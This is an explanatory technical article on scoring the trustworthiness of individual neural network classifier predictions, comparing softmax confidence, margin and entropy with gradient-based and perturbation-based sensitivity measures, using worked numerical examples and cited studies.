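# Scoring the trustworthiness of single neural network predictions from sensitivity and uncertainty

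## What a trust score for a single prediction is, and the baseline it has to beat

A trust score is a number for a single prediction by a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into cats, dogs and horses. The score should be higher when the prediction is correct than when it is wrong, and it must be computable without knowing the right answer. A classifier's accuracy is the share of test inputs that it sorts correctly. Because accuracy is an average, we can tell from an accuracy of 95% that one in twenty predictions was wrong, but not which one.

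That is a problem for a hospital that wants software to read the easy scans and pass the rest to a radiologist, because the hospital has to decide scan by scan. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, write the arrangement down in general form. A function g assigns a number to every input x, and the user picks a threshold τ. If g(x) is at least τ, the prediction goes through; if not, the system holds it back. Any function can serve as g, so long as correct predictions tend to get high values and incorrect ones low values. (A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the accepted predictions as τ moves.)

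One proposal builds g from sensitivity, meaning how much the network's output changes when the input changes a little, and adds a measure of the network's uncertainty. The intuition is that if a barely visible smudge changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog", the "cat" prediction was unreliable to begin with. To be worth the extra computation, the score has to beat the confidence number that the usual kind of neural network classifier already outputs, which is a decent measure of trustworthiness.

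### From logits to confidence

A neural network takes a list of numbers as input. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, is 3,072 numbers. The network combines them through many layers of arithmetic, using a large set of numbers called weights, which are set during training. It outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The prediction is correct if it matches the true label and incorrect otherwise, so calling a wolf a "dog" counts as just as wrong as calling a teapot one.

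Logits can have any size and sign, which makes them awkward to read. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In an invented example, a network assigns three classes the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.107, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. There are three common ways to reduce such an output to one number.

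The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the predicted class, here 0.665. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as the baseline for detecting errors, and it is what people usually mean by a model's "confidence". The logit margin is the gap between the largest and second-largest logits, here 2 − 1 = 1. Predictive entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes. Here it is 0.832 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is 0.758 of the maximum, ln 3 = 1.099, reached when all three probabilities are equal. High entropy means low certainty, so the trust score is the negative entropy.

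| Logits | MSP | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 | 1 | 0.832 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 0.576 | 1 | 0.975 |
| (3, 1, 0) | 0.844 | 2 | 0.524 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 0.867 | 2 | 0.441 |
| (20, 10, 0) | 1.000 | 10 | 0.000 |
| (40, 20, 0) | 1.000 | 20 | 0.000 |

The margin depends only on the top two classes, because it is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities (here, ln(0.665 / 0.245) ≈ 1). Raising the third logit from 0 to 1 therefore doesn't change the margin, but it lowers the MSP and raises the entropy.

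The choice among MSP, the margin and entropy makes little difference on real predictions. Such scores are usually judged by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random correct prediction gets a higher score than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared the scores on 16 combinations of image network and dataset. The average AUROC was 0.876 for MSP, 0.874 for the margin and 0.870 for entropy with its sign flipped. Using the largest logit without comparing it to the other logits gave an average of only 0.804. Ten years earlier, Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that the divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution, a measure closely related to entropy, gave results similar to those of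 MSP.

Sensitivity also involves the gradient, a list of slopes that each give the rate at which the output changes when one number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The input gradient is computed with the weights fixed and has one slope for each input number, or 3,072 for the small photograph. Training uses the parameter gradient, which is computed with the input fixed and has one slope for each weight.

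### Stable, certain, correct

Surviving small changes, having high confidence and being right are separate properties of a prediction, and none of them implies another, though they are easy to confuse.

A prediction is certain when most of the probability is on one class. It is stable when the predicted class stays the same under small changes to the input. Both can be measured when the prediction is made, but whether the prediction is correct depends on the true label. With logits (2, 1, 0), the true class could still be the second or third.

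Kalita and Singh altered each test image in six mild ways (a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression) and recorded label stability, the share of altered copies that keep the original predicted class. On the OCTMNIST retinal scans, seven networks had an average label stability between 0.91 and 0.94 but an accuracy between 0.57 and 0.66. The rotation doesn't change these tiny scans, so every prediction passes that check, but leaving it out only lowers the stability to between about 0.90 and 0.92. Many of the predictions were therefore stable but wrong.

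Part of the reason is that drusen, small deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training scans but a quarter of the test scans. One of the networks recognised 12% of the drusen scans in the test set, and its wrong predictions on the rest were as stable as any other predictions.

Correct predictions can also be unstable. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, JPEG compression alone changed 21.7% of the predictions of four networks whose average error rate was about 14%. Even if every wrong prediction changed, roughly 8% of all predictions must have been correct ones that changed too.

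A network can be accurate and give stable labels without being certain. Kalita and Singh trained the last layer of one CIFAR-10 network for only 50 steps. Its accuracy was 0.793 and its label stability 0.909, but its mean confidence was only 0.255. With ten classes, the top probability is always at least 0.10, so a mean of 0.255 implies that at most 39% of the predictions can reach 0.5. A user who required a confidence of 0.5 would therefore reject at least 61% of the predictions, although about 79% are correct.

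A network can also be confident when it is wrong, most clearly under a deliberate attack. An attacker who follows the input gradient and shifts each colour value by no more than 2/255 of its range can produce wrong predictions with very high confidence. On a mix of clean and attacked images, MSP ranked correct predictions above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.32, which is worse than chance.

A sensitivity score measures stability, and an entropy score measures certainty. Either score is useful only if the property it measures goes along with correctness often enough. Whether it does has to be tested, and the result can vary between datasets.

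### What other people mean by "trust score"

The phrase has several owners, and their numbers are not interchangeable.

The best-known trust score comes from *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018). It is computed from the training data and does not use the network's confidence. For each class, the method first discards a fraction of the training examples that lie in sparse regions, since these may be outliers. The score is then the distance from the new input to the nearest remaining example of any other class, divided by its distance to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class. For example, if the network predicts "cat", the nearest cat is at distance 1.5 and the nearest non-cat is at distance 3, the score is 2. If the distances were swapped, the score would be 0.5, a warning that the input is closer to another class than to the predicted one.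 The distances can be measured between raw inputs or between the values in one of the network's inner layers.

On five small tabular benchmarks, this consistently beat the model's own confidence for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, but on images it mostly did not. Jiang and colleagues report little or no improvement on high-dimensional data, and they call the result on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) essentially negative. In a separate test on handwritten digits, the advantage shrank as the network grew more accurate.

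A theorem about the score shows that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a high score implies agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class for a given input. If 60% of the animals that look exactly like the one in an image are cats, this classifier picks "cat" and is wrong 40% of the time. The theorem therefore identifies unreasonable predictions, meaning those that disagree with the Bayes-optimal classifier, and these are not always the wrong ones.

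Question-answer trust is a different kind of score because computing it requires the true label. *How Much Can We Really Trust You?* (Wong, Wang and Hryniowski, 2020) starts from a thought experiment about people, in which we lose trust in someone who is confidently wrong and also in someone who is right but hesitant. If C is the confidence of the prediction, question-answer trust is C raised to a power α when the prediction is correct, and (1 − C) raised to a power β when it is incorrect. The paper's experiments set both powers to 1. With those settings, the output of 0.665 in the running example earns a trust of 0.665 if the predicted class is right and 0.335 if it is wrong. Anyone who has the true label can check the prediction directly and no longer needs a trust score.

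It would also rank predictions oddly, because a wrong prediction with confidence 0.3 would score 0.7, higher than the correct prediction with confidence 0.665.

None of this is a flaw when question-answer trust is used to grade a model after the fact, which is what Wong and colleagues want it for. Its average over a test set is their NetTrustScore. On 2,500 photographs, ResNet-50 got 0.776 and the smaller MobileNet-V2 got 0.739. ResNet-50 scored higher because it makes fewer mistakes and is more confident when it is right, but its average confidence on its mistakes was also higher, 0.565 against 0.493. Someone who wants to catch individual mistakes might care more about the 0.565. A companion paper, *Where Does Trust Break Down?* (Hryniowski, Wang and Wong, 2020), separates methods that rate an individual answer from methods that rate a whole network, and puts question-answer trust in the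 second group.

*A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions* (2023) bases its score on whether features expected of the predicted object, such as a person's head, overlap with the prediction. The paper tests the score on finding people with YOLOv5, a network that draws boxes around objects. The score needs no true label, so it can run while the system is in use, and a low score comes with a reason a human can understand. The same idea yields a "suspiciousness score" for a whole video frame, which flags frames where the network may have missed a person. Someone has to specify the features beforehand, which is feasible for pedestrians but rather less so for a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes.

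From here on, "trust score" means a number for a single prediction that can be computed without the true label. The scores based on nearest neighbours and expected features fit this definition, but question-answer trust does not.

### Why people distrust softmax confidence

The network's probabilities do not measure how often it is right. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that their networks' wrong predictions had an average confidence of 86% on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100. When they fed random noise to the digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%.

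They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small additions to a logit into large changes in probability. In the running example, raising the top logit from 2 to 3 lifts the MSP from 0.665 to 0.844.

A related complaint concerns scale. Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017), in *Confidence Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Density Modelling*, prove that multiplying all logits by the same number above 1 always raises the top probability. Doubling (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) takes the MSP to 0.867 without any change in which class leads or in what order the others follow. They then took one photograph and multiplied its pixel values by 0.7, 1 and 1.3. The confidence went from 0.879 to 0.925 to 0.969. Nobody would say that a brighter picture of the same object is better evidence. (The proof covers the softmax step only. That brighter pixels scale up the logits is exact just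 for networks without constant offsets in their layers, and the photograph is a single example.)

Their replacement for softmax confidence fits a bell curve to the logits of each class and computes how well a new input's logits fit each curve. On attacked versions of the ImageNet validation photographs, softmax confidence was higher than on the clean image in 5,795 cases, and the replacement score was higher in 2,214. This tests whether confidence falls when the image gets worse, but not whether the new score is any better at ranking correct predictions above incorrect ones.

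The MSP also saturates. The last two rows of the table both show an MSP of 1.000, although one margin is twice the other. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) point out that once the top probability rounds to 1 at the computer's precision, raising the top logit further doesn't change it. They altered a photograph of an arctic fox until a network labelled it "radio" with a confidence of 1, then raised the top logit to about 100, 500 and 4,000 while the confidence stayed at 1. The highest logit for any genuine photograph in the validation set was about 52, so the logits would have revealed the fake even though the softmax output didn't. They could also give an extreme input a modest confidence of around 0.6 by raising two logits together.

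Jiang and colleagues add the most important objection here, that calibrated confidence scores can still rank predictions badly. Even if predictions with a confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time on average, higher confidence may not mean a higher chance of being correct.

### Why it is the baseline anyway

Most of the complaints above are about the level of the confidence, but a trust score's usefulness depends on how it ranks predictions. If the wrong predictions average 86% confidence and the correct ones are closer to 99%, then 86% is a poor estimate of the chance of being right, but it is still a useful warning sign if the user sets the threshold somewhere above it.

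Hendrycks and Gimpel found that, on the same three datasets where the errors had such high confidence, MSP told correct predictions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 97%, 93% and 87%. The AUROC fell as the classifier's error rate rose from under 2% on the digits to about 21% on CIFAR-100. The random noise got an average confidence of 91%, but MSP still separated it from correctly classified digits with an AUROC of 90%, because most of the real digits scored even higher. MSP also separated correct from incorrect predictions on text, with an AUROC of 82% when the classifier judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and 96% when it labelled the parts of speech in newspaper text.

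Correcting the level of the confidence scores does little to improve how they rank predictions. The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant chosen on separate data. In Kalita and Singh's comparison, the average AUROC of MSP was 0.876 both before and after scaling.

The objection about order is the serious one, and it is what every rival score tries to address. Hendrycks and Gimpel themselves built a second detector, based on how well an extra component could reconstruct the input, and it beat MSP on some tasks but not on others. Later, MSP came out best overall in the large comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, and in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) none of the more advanced scores beat it consistently across datasets.

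MSP also takes very little computation. The network already computes the logits to make its prediction, so MSP adds only one exponential per class and a division. Jiang's score requires a search of the training data for every new input, and a sensitivity score requires a gradient computation or further runs of the network. The margin and the entropy take as little computation as MSP, so a new score has to beat whichever of the three does best on the data at hand, and by enough to justify the extra computation.

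## Measuring sensitivity with the gradient at the input

MSP, the margin and the entropy depend only on the logits, so two inputs with identical logits get identical scores. The two predictions can still differ in how sensitive they are to small changes in the input, which the input gradient measures. Computing the gradient takes one extra backward pass through the network and needs no altered copies of the image.

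### The slope of the top probability

Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives ln pₖ = zₖ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Now take the gradient of each side with respect to the input. The left side becomes ∇pₖ / pₖ. The last term on the right becomes Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ, which is the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. Multiplying through by pₖ gives

∇pₖ = pₖ (∇zₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ)

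The bracket is the slope of the predicted class's logit minus that average. If every logit rises at the same rate, the bracket is zero and the confidence does not change.

The gradient can be worked out by hand for an invented network with two input numbers and three logits, z₁ = 2x₁, z₂ = x₂ and z₃ = 2 − x₁ − x₂. Input A is the point (1, 1), which gives the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the running example, and so a confidence of 0.665. The gradients of the logits are their weights, (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the average of these, weighted by the softmax probabilities, is (1.240, 0.155). Subtracting this average from (2, 0) and multiplying by 0.665 gives the gradient of the confidence, (0.505, −0.103). Its length, 0.516, is the gradient norm, the rate at which the confidence falls when the input moves in the direction that lowers it fastest. A step of length 0.01 in that direction lowers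 the confidence from 0.665 to about 0.660.

Input B also has the logits 2, 1 and 0, but every logit changes three times as fast there as at A. This requires a network whose slopes vary between inputs, as they do in real networks. Each entry in the Jacobian, a table of slopes with one row per output and one column per input number, is therefore three times its value at A. The gradient norm is 1.547, and the same small step lowers the confidence to about 0.650. The two predictions are equally trustworthy according to MSP, margin and entropy, but A scores higher than B when the trust score is the negative gradient norm.

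### Saturation, and what to differentiate

With two classes, the formula simplifies to ∇p = p(1 − p)∇m, where m is the margin z₁ − z₂. The gradient of the confidence is therefore the gradient of the margin times p(1 − p), which depends only on the confidence.

| Confidence p | Margin | p(1 − p) | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
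| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.000999 | 0.001 |

Because of saturation, a prediction with 99% confidence has as large a gradient as one with 50% only if its margin changes about 25 times as fast. Unless the margin's slope varies that much from input to input, ranking predictions by gradient norm mostly reproduces the ranking by confidence. A small gradient may therefore reflect only high confidence, and a good AUROC for the gradient norm is not evidence that sensitivity adds anything beyond confidence.

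With more than two classes, the factor is also small when the confidence is low. Suppose a network has ten classes whose logit gradients have equal length and are orthogonal, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the nine classes below the top one. The gradient norm is then the same at a confidence of 0.1, where all ten classes tie, as it is at 0.9. A score based on this norm would give a blind guess the same trustworthiness as a fairly confident answer.

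Training reduces the loss, which is usually −ln of the probability of the true class. The true class is unknown at prediction time, so the predicted class k is used instead, and the gradient of the loss becomes −∇pₖ / pₖ. For input A, the gradient's norm is 0.775. The two-class factor is now 1 − p, shown in the last column of the table. This removes the problem at low confidence, where the factor is largest, but the loss still saturates at high confidence, as the probability does.

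Differentiating the top logit alone avoids saturation, but the result has little to do with the decision. Adding 5x₁ to all three logits of the hand-worked network leaves every probability unchanged at every input, but raises the gradient norm of the top logit at A from 2 to 7. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) note in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* that the Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well than the Jacobian of the probabilities when they compared networks.

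The margin has neither problem. Subtracting one logit from the other cancels anything common to both, and no factor shrinks the gradient when the network is confident. The margin's gradient at A is (2, 0) − (0, 1) = (2, −1), with norm 2.236, and at B the norm is 6.708.

### Norms and units

The choice of norm depends on which disturbances matter. The Euclidean norm used so far fits a disturbance with a fixed total length. If each input number may move by at most ε, the largest first-order change in confidence is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, which is 0.608ε at A. Two images whose gradients have equal Euclidean norms can have very different sums, depending on whether the steep slopes are concentrated in a few pixels or the slopes are similar across all pixels, so the choice of norm can change the ranking.

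The gradient norm measures sensitivity in the worst direction, and ordinary noise rarely points that way. In a photograph of 3,072 numbers, a random step typically changes the confidence by about 1/55 as much as a worst-case step of the same length (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072). So even when the gradient norm is large, the label can stay the same under a lot of random noise.

Sensitivity can also be measured with the whole Jacobian. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures the average case. Novak and colleagues show that faint Gaussian noise in the input moves the output probabilities by an expected squared distance equal to the noise variance times the squared Frobenius norm. The spectral norm gives the largest change in the whole output for a step of unit length in any direction. For the probabilities at A, the Frobenius norm is 0.673 and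 the spectral norm is 0.643. Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per class. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, estimate that doing this for all 1.2 million ImageNet training photographs would take almost as much computation as training the network.

The units of the input also affect the gradient. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every slope is 255 times smaller, but the ranking stays the same because the change affects all images equally. In a table with a person's age in years and income in dollars, the slopes have different units, and the norm means little until both columns are on a comparable scale. Rescaling each image by its own contrast can change the ranking, because it stretches a washed-out photograph more than a vivid one. Text has no pixels to perturb, so the usual substitute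 is the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each word. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026), for instance, starts its analysis of gradient sensitivity in language models from small Gaussian noise added to these embeddings.

### From a slope to a distance

Dividing the margin by its slope gives an estimate of how far the input is from the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the two leading classes tie. For a small step δ, the margin is approximately m + ∇m·δ. The shortest step that brings this to zero points straight against the gradient and has length

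d ≈ m / ‖∇m‖

For A this is 1 / 2.236 = 0.447, and for B it is 1 / 6.708 = 0.149. The estimate is exact at A because the hand-worked network is linear. The step ends at (0.6, 1.2), where the first two logits are both 1.2 and the third is 0.2.

This ratio and the gradient norm of the probability can disagree about which prediction is more stable. Suppose one two-class prediction has a confidence of 0.99 and a margin slope of 20, and another has a confidence of 0.9 and a margin slope of 4. The gradient norms of the probability are 0.198 and 0.36, so the first prediction looks more stable. But its estimated distance to the boundary is 0.23, and the second's is 0.55. The first has the smaller gradient norm despite its steeper margin slope because the probability saturates near 1. Temperature scaling doesn't change the ratio, because dividing all logits by a constant divides the margin and its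 slope by the same constant.

With more than two classes, the nearest boundary may not be the one with the runner-up. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) makes this point for distances in a network's inner layers, and it also holds at the input. At A, the distance to the third class is 2 / √10 = 0.632, so the runner-up is nearest, but if the gap to the third class closed twice as fast, the third class would be nearer. A careful estimate therefore computes the ratio for every rival class and keeps the smallest.

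The straight-line approximation is accurate only close to the input. Networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, are exactly linear within small regions, but their slope can change from one region to the next. The estimate is reliable if the boundary comes before the first change in slope. Otherwise, one can search directly for the nearest point where two classes tie. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) does this by solving a constrained optimisation problem for each rival class, which takes far more computation than a gradient.

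The numerator of d is the logit margin, one of the baseline scores. If ‖∇m‖ were the same for every input, d would rank predictions exactly as the margin does. Networks trained to withstand attacks seem to come close to this. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) finds that in such networks the logit margin is a good stand-in for the distance when identifying inputs whose predicted class a small perturbation could change. The gradient is hardly worth computing in that case, but d is more promising for networks with ordinary training, where ‖∇m‖ may vary more between inputs.

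### How steep the surroundings are

A gradient describes a single point, and the network may behave differently a short distance away. The local Lipschitz constant covers a whole neighbourhood. Take every pair of inputs within distance r of x, divide the change in the output by the distance between the two inputs, and find the largest ratio:

L(x, r) = sup ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖

The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that none of the ratios exceeds. For a smooth function, the supremum becomes the spectral norm of the Jacobian as the neighbourhood shrinks to the point x, and the global Lipschitz constant when the neighbourhood widens to all possible inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) derives the exact global constant for linear logits followed by a softmax, which is the largest distance between the weight lists of any two classes, divided by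 2√2. For the hand-worked network this is 1.118, compared with 0.643 at A.

Deep networks have no such formula. Computing their global constant exactly is NP-hard, so the time required probably becomes impractical as the network grows. The simplest upper bound, the product of the layers' constants, is nearly useless. For ResNet50, a standard image network, Khromov and Singh found that this bound exceeded the largest slope they measured on real photographs by about 40 orders of magnitude.

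A certified local bound is more useful because it turns the estimated distance into a guarantee. If the logits' local Lipschitz constant around x is at most L, no step shorter than m / (√2 L) can change the label, provided this distance lies inside the neighbourhood where the bound holds. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes candidate distances this way. For A, whose logits have a constant of 2.303, the result is 0.307, which is safe but conservative because the true distance is 0.447.

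High confidence at x puts no limit on L, so a network can be correct and nearly certain at x even if its output changes extremely steeply nearby. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that for any margin, any loss above zero and any constant C, there is a classifier and an input with a larger margin, a smaller loss and a local Lipschitz constant above C.

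The gradient at an input can be zero even when a small change to the input would change the label. For example, suppose the input is a single number x, and the margin is 10 up to x = 0.01 and then falls by 1,000 per unit of x. At x = 0 the confidence is 0.99995 and the gradient is zero, so the prediction appears perfectly stable under every score based on the gradient, yet the label changes at x = 0.02. Asante and colleagues accordingly list gradients, along with loss, entropy and margin, among the measures that use only the point itself, and they instead test the surrounding region with altered copies of the input.

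A steep gradient can also make the decision boundary seem close when there is none. If the margin is 10 + sin(1000x), its slope at x = 0 is 1,000 and the estimated distance to the boundary is 0.01. But the margin never drops below 9, so the label never changes.

The theorem proves that such cases can exist but doesn't show how often they occur in networks trained in practice. It rules out a general guarantee based on margin and loss. A margin or a gradient could still be a good score on average, which is what matters for ranking predictions.

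### Comparing directions instead of lengths

The methods so far depend on the length of a gradient. *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis* (Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compares gradients' directions instead. The method treats each class in turn as if it were the right answer, computes the input gradient of the resulting loss, and keeps only the sign of each slope. It then computes the cosine similarity between the sign vectors for every pair of classes, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

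For input A, the three sign patterns are (−, +), (+, −) and (+, +). The first two are opposite, with a similarity of −1, and the third is at right angles to both. Input B gives the same result because tripling every slope does not change its sign. Geometric gradient analysis therefore cannot distinguish A from B, although the gradient norm can.

Schwinn and colleagues found that for clean, correctly classified images, the gradients of the classes the network did not predict mostly pointed the same way, and the predicted class's gradient pointed the opposite way. The alignment among the gradients of the classes not predicted was weaker for attacked or unfamiliar images.

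Part of this pattern follows from algebra. The loss gradients of all the classes, each weighted by its probability, sum to zero before the method reduces them to signs, so the predicted class's gradient always points opposite to the weighted average of the others. With only two classes, the similarity is −1 for every input (unless the gradient vanishes) and gives the method no information. With more classes, the informative part is how much the rival classes' gradients agree with one another.

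To score a prediction, the method splits the pairs into those that include the predicted class and those that do not, and summarises each group with five statistics: mean, maximum, minimum, standard deviation and energy. An outlier detector fitted only to correctly classified training inputs then flags unusual combinations of these ten numbers. The comparison below includes the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an input lies from the training classes inside the network. Unlike the detector described here, the Mahalanobis detector needs attacked examples for training.

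| Data | MSP | Mahalanobis | Geometric gradient analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.861 | 0.924 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.827 | 0.900 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.552 | 0.682 | 0.980 |
| Fetal heart recordings | 0.118 | not tested | 0.969 |

These AUROCs are for a different task and measure how well each score separates clean test inputs from noisy, rotated, attacked and foreign ones (such as house numbers shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10). Much of the gap comes from attacks designed to produce confident errors. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the clean CIFAR-10 images, the method caught 92.6% of these attacks and MSP caught none. MSP did better on attacks that stopped right at the decision boundary, where confidence is low anyway, catching 97.5% against the method's 93.2%. The method caught 84.2% of the foreign images, compared with 77.2% for MSP and 88.2% for the Mahalanobis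 method.

The study's plots include ordinary mistakes on clean inputs, but these AUROCs do not. A detector could reach the same AUROCs by recognising strange images and still be no better than MSP at finding a clean photograph of a cat that the network classifies as a dog.

Schwinn and colleagues also attacked their own detector by searching for perturbations that change the label while keeping the rival gradients in agreement. Detection fell to between 70% and 72% on the three image datasets. But the two goals conflicted, so the attack changed the label of only 561 to 1,354 of 10,000 images, depending on the dataset, while an ordinary attack succeeded on all of them.

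The method computes one gradient per class, so a hundred for CIFAR-100. Using only the five most probable classes lowered the AUROC on that dataset from 0.980 to 0.977, so most of the computation can be skipped with little loss.

Before comparing classes, they had tried using the predicted class's gradient alone. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each image and checked whether the loss sloped down from the copies towards the original, as it would if the original were at a local minimum. This separated correct from incorrect predictions to some degree on MNIST but did not scale to CIFAR-10. The check used only the gradients' directions, so these results don't show how well the gradient norm would work.

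### Gradient norms of correct and incorrect predictions

Two experiments give reason to expect a network's slope to be steeper at inputs it gets wrong. Khromov and Singh trained a network on 45 points in a plane, in three overlapping classes, and mapped its slope across the plane. The slope was steepest near the decision boundaries, where many of the mistakes are also likely to be. Novak and colleagues measured sensitivity along closed curves through the space of possible digit images and found that it dropped sharply near the training images. An unusual input, far from the training data, should therefore tend to have a larger gradient.

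Novak and colleagues then took five networks for each of four datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All the networks fitted their training data perfectly or almost perfectly. For each of 1,000 test images, they plotted the Jacobian norm of the probabilities against the loss. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones.

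Saturation explains the second group. If the logit slopes are roughly equal, the gradient of the true class's probability p is nearly proportional to p(1 − p). Its norm is then small when p is close to 1 and the network is confidently right, peaks at p = 0.5, and is small again when p is close to 0 and the network is confidently wrong. In the two-class case, the factor for a prediction with 99% confidence is 0.0099 whether the prediction is right or wrong. The gradient norm of the probability thus tends to miss the same confident errors that MSP misses. Novak and colleagues called the norm promising for confidence estimation and left that use to future research.

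Khromov and Singh compared the Jacobian norms of correct and incorrect predictions for one ResNet20 network on CIFAR-10. High norms were more frequent among the incorrect predictions, but the correlation between the norm and the loss was only 0.03, too low for the norm to serve as a simple gauge of how bad a prediction is. Correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so the loss could still rise and then fall with the norm, or depend on it only for the steepest few inputs. They appear to have used the Jacobian of the logits, which lacks the p(1 − p) factor. They were studying the network's largest slope and did not test the norm as an error detector, so there is no AUROC to compare with that of MSP.

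Most later work addresses other questions. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extends the link between sensitivity and test loss to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, but it compares whole networks, so its results cannot be used to decide which predictions to reject. The most direct support for a sensitivity score comes from *RAT* (2025), which detects misclassified inputs by their distance to the decision boundary, measured by the largest change to any single input number. *RAT* reports that this distance outperformed common confidence scores on many benchmarks. This result favours the distance over the raw gradient norm, as the saturation argument suggests, but much of the distance's success could come from the margin it includes.

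## Measuring sensitivity by changing the input and running the model again

A gradient describes how the network responds to vanishingly small changes, so it can be zero at an input whose predicted label flips a short distance away. To measure the effect of a change of realistic size, one can make the change and run the network again. Because this needs no gradient, it works on a model that someone else hosts and that returns only probabilities. It also works with changes that have no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression, which rounds numbers off.

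The network classifies the original input and K altered copies of it, and the score measures how much the outputs differ. This takes K + 1 forward passes (runs of the network from input to output). Most of the difficulty is in choosing how to alter the input.

### Choosing the changes

An altered copy should keep its true label. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so a network that changes its answer is right. Kalita and Singh checked whether their own mild changes kept the true label by having a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about pictures) classify 360 altered photographs and 60 unaltered ones without seeing the labels. It gave the original class all 420 times. No human raters repeated the check, and the sample left out the retinal scans, where a non-specialist would have the most trouble telling whether a change matters.

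Changes to the input that are too weak flip no labels, so every prediction gets the same score, while changes that are too strong flip good predictions along with bad ones. Kalita and Singh tried five strengths, and the weakest nearly always worked best.

The kind of change matters too. Random noise is easy to produce, but it rarely shifts the input in a direction the network is sensitive to. Rotations, blurs and changes in lighting at least resemble what happens to real photographs. One can also use the network's gradients to choose the change, but this takes more computation.

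### Label stability and confidence deviation

Kalita and Singh's Decision Consistency Framework applies the six mild changes listed earlier at fixed strengths. The two-degree rotation leaves black corners, and brightness and contrast each increase by a factor of 1.1. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 1% of the pixel range, the blur mixes each pixel slightly with its neighbours, and the JPEG quality is 75. The framework applies these changes at the image's original resolution, before any enlargement to the network's input size.

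Let ŷ be the predicted class for the original and c its confidence, and let ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾ and c⁽ᵏ⁾ be the same quantities for the k-th copy. Label stability S and confidence deviation D are

S = (1/K) Σₖ 1[ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾ = ŷ]

D = (1/K) Σₖ |c − c⁽ᵏ⁾|

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the bracket holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original has the logits (2, 1, 0), and so a confidence of 0.665 in the first class, and the six copies come out as follows (the numbers are invented).

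| Copy | Predicted class | Confidence | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1 | 0.620 | 0.045 |
| Brightness | 1 | 0.680 | 0.015 |
| Contrast | 1 | 0.670 | 0.005 |
| Noise | 1 | 0.640 | 0.025 |
| Blur | 1 | 0.580 | 0.085 |
| JPEG | 2 | 0.500 | 0.165 |

Five of the six copies keep the label, so S is 0.833, and the deviations average 0.057. The framework then takes a weighted average of the two numbers to get one consistency score.

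With six copies, label stability can take only seven values, and many predictions tie for the highest. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, Kalita and Singh's flip rates imply that at least 85% of their convolutional networks' predictions kept the same label under all six changes. Confidence deviation can still rank these predictions, which all have the same label stability.

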